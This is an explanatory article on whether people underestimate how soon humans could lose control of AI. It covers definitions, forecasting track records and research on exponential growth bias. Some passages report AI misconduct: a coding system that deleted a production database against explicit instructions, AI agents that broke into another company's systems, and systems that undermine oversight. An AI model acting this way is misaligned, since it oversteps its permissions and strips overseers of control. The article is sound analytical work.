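# Do people underestimate how soon humans could lose control of AI? The psychological explanations and how they have been tested

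## What losing control of AI means, and what it would be to misjudge its timing

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing wrote about this worry as early as 1951. It has not happened on a large scale. Experts disagree about whether it ever will, and those who take the possibility seriously disagree about when.

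Many researchers think that the public and many experts expect dangerous AI to arrive later than it probably will. They blame familiar weaknesses of human judgement, such as a poor intuition for quantities that keep doubling and a habit of expecting next year to look like this one. They may be right, but to say that someone has misjudged the timing of an event, they need to specify which event they mean, what the person forecast, and what would count as getting it wrong.

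### Which event

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term "loss of control" for severe cases, in which general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their main concern is an active form, in which the systems undermine oversight. They distinguish this from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting.

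An older definition describes the same thing by its effects. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if the humans alive at the time could not stop or reverse the transformation even if they all agreed that it should stop. People might still be able to steer the change a little, so prepotence is not quite the same as catastrophe.

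This definition does not require AI to be smarter than people in general. Critch and Krueger give the example of a virus, which can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any sense, just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. They think that very fast replication, great skill at manipulating people, or the ability to do science and engineering without human help could each be enough. If they are right, people could lose control of AI before it matches humans at everything. They could also lose control long afterwards, or never. The date when AI reaches "human level" is therefore a poor estimate of when people would lose control.

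In everyday use, the term covers much smaller events. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July 2026, which a British monitoring project gathered from users' posts on X. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the phrase to an incident that month in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Both articles describe important events that people contained.

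How much hangs on the choice of definition is clear from a comparison by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On that wording, Stix and colleagues argue, loss of control has arguably happened already: a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. On the wording of the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", it has not, since people regained control easily. (Stix and colleagues could not tell whether that edition covered cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording does cover them.)

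They propose sorting events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and costly to contain, though still possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. The scale is rough, because they measured both severity and persistence by estimated economic cost and found only 12 scenarios in the literature concrete enough for such an estimate. It still helps explain some disagreements about timing, since someone who dates loss of control to 2025 and someone who expects it in 2050 may agree about every fact and differ only in what they mean by the term. The claim that people underestimate the danger concerns the upper part of this scale, where people cannot easily stop the harm.

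The point of no return may not have a clear date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by levels, up to a fifth at which corrective measures no longer work, and describes a gradual onset as more likely than a sudden one. Critch and Krueger say a system could become prepotent some time after its deployment, possibly without its developers noticing. In either case, people could pass the point of no return and only work out later when it was.

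### Capable when, and then what?

People often confuse three questions: when AI will be capable enough to escape human control, whether control will fail if AI becomes that capable, and, if it does fail, when.

According to the Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, losing control of AI requires more than a capable system. The system must also have a propensity to use its abilities against human control, and people must have deployed it where it has enough access to do so.

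The arithmetic is simple. Assume that control cannot fail until AI is capable enough. Then

P(loss of control by 2035) = P(capable by 2035) × P(control has failed by 2035, given that AI is capable by then).

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be capable enough by 2035 for humans to lose control of it, and a 20% chance that, if it is, they will have lost control by then. Her probability of losing control by 2035 is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Ben expects faster progress and puts capability by 2035 at 80%, but he trusts the safeguards more and puts the chance of failure at only 5%, which gives 4%. Ben therefore has a shorter AI timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability) but a lower estimate of the danger. If AI then advances faster than Anna expected, she underestimated the pace of progress, but she may not have underestimated the chance of losing control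 by 2035, because her 20% might have been too high.

Asking when humans will lose control of AI also assumes that they will. If Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that this will ever happen, there is no year by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have happened. She can give a probability for each year, or a likely date assuming it happens, but it makes no sense to ask for her "expected date" without that assumption.

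Surveys have mostly covered the timing of advanced AI and the harm it might do as separate questions. In a 2016 survey quoted by Critch and Krueger, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Neither answer is a date for loss of control, and deriving one from them would require extra assumptions about how and when things would go wrong.

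### What one forecast can and cannot show

That survey result is a good example of how to state a forecast, because probabilities by year (10% by 2025, 50% by 2061) show how unsure the forecaster is, and a single year doesn't. The year at which the probability reaches 50% is the forecaster's median, so a median of 2061 still leaves half the probability for earlier years. For a group, "median forecast" can also mean the middle forecast when all the members' forecasts are put in order.

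The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. Machines still can't, but we cannot tell from this whether the estimate was wrong, because an event given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. If machines had reached that point by 2025, it would have counted somewhat against the estimate, but one such surprise proves very little, since events given a 10% chance should sometimes happen.

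Many forecasts together can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. If she gives 10% to each of twenty separate events, about two should happen. If six do, she has either had bad luck or been giving these events too little probability. If 10% were right, six or more would happen only about once in ninety tries. If she gives 10% to each of a hundred separate events and thirty happen, luck is no longer a serious explanation, because the odds against thirty or more happening by chance are tens of millions to one.

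This only works if the events are independent, and with AI they often are not. Suppose forecasters are asked whether AI will pass each of a hundred exams by next year. One unexpected improvement in training methods could let it pass most of them, and a forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would get most of the questions wrong because of a single mistake. A long list of AI questions from the same two or three years therefore provides far fewer independent tests than its length suggests.

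### Errors, biases and honest disagreements

An error is a forecast that misses. Everyone makes errors, and a few in the same direction can easily happen by chance. A forecaster who is equally likely to guess too early or too late will still guess too late on seven or more of ten dates about one time in six.

To count as a bias, the errors must also keep going in one direction, and a mechanism must predict where they will appear. The mechanism is needed because direction alone can't distinguish flawed judgement from a shared surprise. As with the hundred exams, a single development that nobody could have foreseen will make everyone's forecasts late together. One possible mechanism is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. If this bias is the cause, forecasts should fall further behind the longer the period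 they cover, and they should be about right for things that grow by the same amount each year. If forecasts are equally late for both kinds of growth, the cause is something else.

People can also disagree about AI risk without anyone being biased. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in earlier tournaments, was 0.38%, and months of argument changed few minds. The two medians cannot both be right, but the gap between them does not show which group is mistaken, much less that the lower figure comes from a psychological failing. People who start from different views of how the world works can read the same thin evidence and reasonably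 reach very different estimates. Either side can be tempted to attribute the other's estimate to bias and its own to the facts.

### Three ways to test for a bias

The most direct test is to score forecasts whose outcomes are now known. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, and lower scores are better. The average score over many questions measures how good the forecasts were, and comparing the probabilities with how often the events happened shows whether they were too low or too high, but neither shows why.

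Another approach, which gets closer to the cause, is to look for the pattern that a particular bias would produce. If people judge AI by whatever comes easily to mind, their forecasts should shift after a famous AI success and drift back as the memory fades. But several causes can produce the same pattern. People might also shift their forecasts after a famous success because it gave them new information.

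Researchers can address this with experiments that change one factor and hold the rest constant. For example, they might tell one randomly chosen group that a trend "doubles every four months" and show another a table of past values for the same trend. They would then ask both groups where the trend will stand in two years. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference. Such an experiment can't establish whether the effect is large outside the laboratory, among people who forecast AI for a living and can look up the trend.

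All three face the same difficulty because loss of control has not happened, so nobody can score a forecast of it. Researchers score substitutes instead: results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for AI systems), the length of task that a system can finish, and the dates of technical milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill on such questions carries over to forecasting loss of control. They point out that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her because of that record. After a few elections, researchers could tell if a group of forecasters consistently overestimated incumbents' chances, but they have no outcomes against which to check forecasts of an AI catastrophe for a similar bias.

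They also point out that a habit of exaggerating very small risks is practically impossible to detect from a track record. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a forecast below 1%, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score, assuming the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk do run too high.

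This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's exact figure for extinction, but a weaker one against forecasts of capability. Those forecasts typically involve probabilities of 10% or 50%, and many can be checked within a few years. A forecaster who consistently expects capabilities too late will therefore leave a visible record, even after allowing for correlation between the questions. The alien-landing objection applies most strongly to the separate question of whether control would then fail. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, treat AI behaviour that undermines control in today's systems as an early warning. Such a warning can make a loss of control more or less believable, but it doesn't provide an outcome against which to score a predicted date.

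## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2016, several groups have forecast AI progress with dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were. Most of the forecasts are about test scores, technical milestones and company revenue. The question most closely related to loss of control is about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models.

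The oldest useful set of forecasts comes from the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which included questions about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it.

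Levermore (2023) checked the researchers' forecasts six and a half years later. He added up the probabilities they had given for reaching each of 32 milestones by then, counting a 30% chance as 0.3 of a milestone, and found that they had in effect expected about 9. He judged that 10 had been reached. He was 90% confident that the right number lay between 7 and 15, because some judgements, such as whether an AI answers open-ended questions well, are partly subjective.

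He also tried shifting all the forecast dates. The real forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. As a group, their forecasts were not noticeably too early or too late.

The score makes the researchers' forecasts look slightly better than they were. They were better at predicting how many milestones would be reached than which ones. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would be reached could also have scored 0.21 by giving each a 31% chance. The researchers did have some idea of the order, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones. His method of rounding their probabilities down probably also made their score somewhat worse.

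The researchers tended to forecast text and coding milestones too late, and games and robotics milestones too early. Alexander graded the same list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. The early ones included transcribing speech and writing simple Python, and the late ones included folding laundry and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat those players by then.

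Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents. This time Alexander, writing in 2023, counted nine milestones that came sooner than the median forecast and none that came later. No milestone could have been late yet, because the earliest of the new median dates was 2024.

The forecasts for the nine milestones were still substantially wrong. In eight of the nine cases, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance that the milestone would be met so early, and a few had already been met before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Perhaps some respondents assumed that questions about milestones already met referred to something harder, but that can't explain the errors on the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges,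 ChatGPT met about three months after the survey. The researchers had put those between four and ten years away.

### The benchmarks that ran ahead

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade because the outcome is a number that nobody has to debate. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The two that matter most are MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

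*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the best model got about 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely.

The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, and its makers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the forecasters' miss on MATH would have been much smaller. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a spread the forecasters could enter, so some of them may have been less sure than they looked.

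The software's limit wasn't the main problem, because a separate forecast made without it was also too low. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a team with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for that forecast, which covered MATH scores in 2026. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive. He suspects that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, though nobody had recorded such forecasts in advance. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, gathered remarks from researchers who said in 2023 that ChatGPT and its successor had surprised them. These remarks are weak evidence compared with forecasts recorded in advance, because researchers who weren't surprised had less reason to speak up.

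In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they turned out well. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the result on MMLU at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well or slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did fine on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month of information.

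*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress in this experiment. That description fits the first year much better than the second. After seeing one big jump, some people who thought hard about these benchmarks stopped underestimating progress.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest test took place at about the same time. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed so widely about human extinction. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

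By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
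|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts on every question.

If each figure is the probability that the group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with an average near 50%. If the four questions were also independent, such a forecaster would by chance average 9.7% or lower about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or lower about once in 25.

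The four questions aren't independent, though, because two are about mathematics and the other two are about answering questions on text. If we treat all four as one question, the superforecasters gave the outcome a one-in-ten chance and the experts gave it a one-in-four chance, and every forecaster is sometimes surprised by that much. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two extremes. It counts more against the superforecasters than against the experts, but it isn't as strong as a thousand to one against either group.

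The superforecasters were wrong partly because they didn't know how capable AI already was. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH in 2024. Minerva's score of 50% came out around the time they were submitting these forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* attributes their low forecasts to their failure to predict it. They raised their forecasts a lot in the final stage. The AI experts may have done better in the first stage simply because they had heard about Minerva's result.

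Knowing about Minerva did not fully correct the AI experts' underestimate of progress on MATH. Their final median forecast for 2024 was 80%, but the best score by the end of that year was 94.8%, according to a separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*.

### Too slow about AI, or about everything?

These forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy, which suggests that they didn't underestimate AI progress simply because they expect too little of new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

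On both of these climate technology questions, as on AI, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI because experts generally expect more progress than generalists do, and AI happened to progress a lot. A handful of questions is too few to tell whether this explanation is right, but the possibility is a reason not to conclude from the table that AI experts understand the pace of AI better.

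Steinhardt's contest had a similar exception within AI. One of its four benchmarks measures how well a system recognises images deliberately altered to fool it. Forecasters expected a score of 70.4% by June 2022, but the actual score was somewhat lower. Scores on the fourth benchmark, for recognising what happens in videos, rose somewhat faster than forecast.

Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and both groups clearly beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules. The no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate.

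The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well for questions like these, but not for predicting scores on the MATH benchmark. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

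The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, hoping to learn whose views about long-term risk deserve more trust. The correlations were all close to zero. People who were good at short-run questions were not consistently more or less worried about AI than those who were bad at them, so we can't use the scores to judge which group had the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

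More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run for an AI model in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and predicted that a run would cost over $1 billion by 2025.

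### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The forecasts for 2025 came from a very different group, 421 people who responded when the website AI Digest invited predictions of where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and others. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

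So if anyone was going to expect too much of AI, it was these people. Here is how their median forecasts compare with what happened:

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
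| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that scores on this benchmark also rose more slowly than the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, but the forecast of 88% was ambitious, because all the models Epoch had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems.

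The OSWorld forecast is harder to judge. Epoch called it fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, but later corrected that figure to 72.6%. Most of the tasks also changed in an update that July, so the models were scored on a somewhat different test from the one the forecasters had considered.

The combined forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The median early forecast was about 30% below the eventual result and the median later forecast about 10% above it, so the errors largely offset each other when the two groups were combined. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) also notes that forecasts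 were generally higher after the announcement.

The forecast for Cybench was the clearest miss on a benchmark, 20 percentage points too low. A few dozen forecasters had written down their reasons, and Epoch AI thinks two of these explain most of the error. Some forecasters said the tasks looked very hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench might be useful for cyberattacks and would bring the company more scrutiny. This second mistake is about how companies behave, so a forecaster could make it even with an excellent sense of how fast AI was improving.

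The forecasters made a similar mistake about OpenAI's risk ratings. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in several areas, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy (which includes the ability to avoid being shut down) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI stopped rating a fourth category, persuasion.

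The 30% was the worst of these. Many forecasters had argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new kind of threat. They may have been right, but the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training, and they underestimated how soon that would happen. With only three questions, and OpenAI deciding all of the answers, I would not put much weight on the total. (Forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30% do all come true together about one time in nine.)

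Revenue was the largest miss in the survey. The forecasters saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an out-of-date number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and it grew about 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion. The correct starting figure would have closed only a small part of the gap, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

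Some of the forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, about 87% of these ranges contained it, so the forecasters were, if anything, slightly too cautious. The share was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue, so their revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores from people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 with forecasts from people who expected this later. The first group predicted higher scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

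### A panel that keeps forecasting

These were mostly one-off exercises. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. Most of their forecasts run to 2030 or beyond, but a couple can already be compared with what happened.

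One forecast was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute thinks this suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

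The forecast was probably too low, though perhaps not by as much as the two identical 33% figures suggest, because the test was small. A reader commented below the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question used the best score by any model, so a lucky result like that would count.

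The other forecast concerns time horizons, which the organisation METR uses to measure AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

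On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and only about 20 minutes below the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months left.

The same survey asked when a model would complete tasks of at least eight hours at that success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts did, but they now expected this milestone sooner. They have also raised some of their other expectations for AI. The public's date is much later than the other two, but it is too early to tell how accurate it is.

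### Who was wrong, and about what

Many of these misses overlap, so they can't simply be added up. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and the olympiad also tests mathematics. Most of the nine early milestones from the second researcher survey arrived with ChatGPT. All of these forecasters made largely the same mistake of underestimating how quickly language models would get good at exams, mathematics and code after 2021.

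That is still an important error, and nearly all the forecasters in 2021 and 2022 erred by guessing too low. Superforecasters were furthest off. AI experts in the tournament also guessed too low, but by less. The researchers of 2016 did not tend to be too early or too late overall, although they too expected progress on text and code later than it came. For robots, video games and resistance to doctored images, most errors were in the other direction, with progress expected sooner than it came.

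The later forecasts give more mixed evidence. LEAP's experts seem to have been too low on programming, judging by 15 problems. The AI Digest crowd did well on most benchmarks, so people can forecast AI progress without always expecting it too late, at least when they look one year ahead, follow the field closely and already expect a lot from it. But the same forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, and they were wrong by almost half about AI companies' revenue. An explanation that blames underestimation on a general weakness of human judgement has to account for their success on RE-Bench as well as their failure on revenue.

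## Why people misjudge exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is one of the weaknesses that researchers blame for forecasts that place AI advances too late. When a quantity grows by a constant percentage, each increase is larger than the last, and people tend to underestimate how large the quantity will become.

### Guessing the next number

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria told students that a pollution index had been 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000.

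People's guesses in such tasks were far too low. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, they behaved as if they multiplied by the same number each year, but too small a number, because they took account of only a fraction, β, of the exponent. For most people β was about 0.2 if they saw a table of numbers and about 0.04 if they saw a graph. With a β of 0.2, someone would multiply the pollution index by about 1.2 each year and arrive at roughly 400. With 0.04 she would arrive at about 180. Even a straight line through the last two values reaches 613. (The formula has a second parameter, for how willing a person is to name large numbers. A generous setting lifts the 400 to about 1,000, which is still more than twenty times too low.)

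To extend an exponential series, people have to estimate how fast it is growing and then apply that rate, and they can go wrong at either step. Wagenaar and Timmers argue in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that most of the error comes from estimating the rate. When people extended a series one year at a time, they correctly used the same multiplier at every step, but the multiplier was too small.

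Giving people more data did not improve their answers. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers, and the students who saw seven gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. They favour the explanation that people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the numbers are closer together.

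Inverting the series did help. For example, a report can give the falling average time between two crimes instead of the rising number of crimes. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right.

People extend straight lines much more accurately than exponential curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, and the participants' extensions of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. A general reluctance to predict change would have made these linear extensions too low as well, so the error on exponential trends needs a more specific explanation. That error was smaller among people who knew more mathematics and when the graph used a logarithmic scale, where equal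 distances represent equal multiples and exponential growth becomes a straight line. However, in an experiment described in LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), members of the public understood logarithmic graphs of deaths poorly, and the choice of scale affected which policies they preferred.

### A formula for the error

Banks and lenders usually state the rate of growth, so their customers only have to apply it. Economists have found that people still get this wrong. Stango and Zinman, who studied the bias in household finance in 2009, used a simple version of the 1975 formula that keeps β and drops the second parameter. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set it beside a different formula by the economists Levy and Tasoff, in which a person's belief is a mixture of exponential and straight-line growth.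 If a quantity starts at K and grows at rate r per period, the person believes that after t periods it will be

α × K(1 + r)^t + (1 − α) × K(1 + rt).

The weight α runs from 0, for someone who sees the growth as linear, to 1, for someone who sees it correctly.

Take an AI model with a time horizon of one hour, and suppose that the best time horizon doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so the horizon reaches 64 hours. A person with an α of 0 adds one hour every four months instead and expects 7 hours. She also expects the horizon to pass 40 hours, a full working week, after 13 years, when it will really take less than two. Here is what people between these extremes would expect:

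| α | Horizon expected after two years | Time expected until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 64 hours | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 35.5 hours | 2.1 years |
| 0.1 | 12.7 hours | 2.8 years |
| 0.01 | 7.6 hours | 3.8 years |
| 0 (linear) | 7 hours | 13 years |

Someone with an α of 0.1 underestimates the horizon by a factor of five, but her date is only a year late. Even a 1% weight on exponential growth brings the date forward from 13 years to under four, because the exponential part soon outgrows everything else. The 13-year estimate therefore applies only to someone who sees no compounding, and even for her it depends on how she hears the trend described. If she hears the same trend described as eightfold growth per year, she projects a straight line of seven more hours a year and reaches 40 hours in under six years.

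The older formula implies a longer delay. A person who accounts for only a fifth of the exponent will expect everything to take five times as long, so she will expect 40 hours to be almost nine years away. Both formulas can describe someone whose guesses about size are much too low, but they imply quite different mistakes about dates. The claim about AI is that people expect it too late, so it would help to know what dates people give when asked.

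### Asking how many and asking how long

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students to imagine a country in which 974 people had caught a disease. They ran the study on 25 and 26 March 2020, when schools and most shops in Switzerland were closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the students were studying science or mathematics subjects, and Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators.

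The researchers told some students that infections were growing by 26% a day and others that infections were doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. They also varied the question, asking some students how many people would have caught the disease after 30 days and others how long it would take to reach a million. The right answers are about a million people and 30 days.

| Question | Median answer if told "26% a day" | Median answer if told "doubles every 3 days" |
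|---|---|---|
| How many people after 30 days? | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| How long until a million? | 30 days | 30 days |

When students were given the growth rate as a daily percentage and asked to estimate a number, 90% guessed too low. Their median answer was not far above 8,600, the number that straight-line growth would give. Among students given the doubling time instead, 67% guessed too low. When the question asked for a length of time, fewer students underestimated the growth, which here meant giving too long a period. The share was 42% with the daily percentage and 21% with the doubling time.

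The median answers about time were exactly right, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed, flattened picture of the curve. Anyone who believes that infections will reach only 15,000 on day 30 must also believe that they will reach a million after day 30. Different students answered the two questions, but they were randomly assigned to their groups, so the difference in their answers must have come mostly from the question itself. Timmers and Wagenaar saw something similar with their falling series in the 1970s. They asked some students when a series would reach a certain level. The right answer was always five years ahead, and at least three-quarters of the typical answers were no more than two years late.

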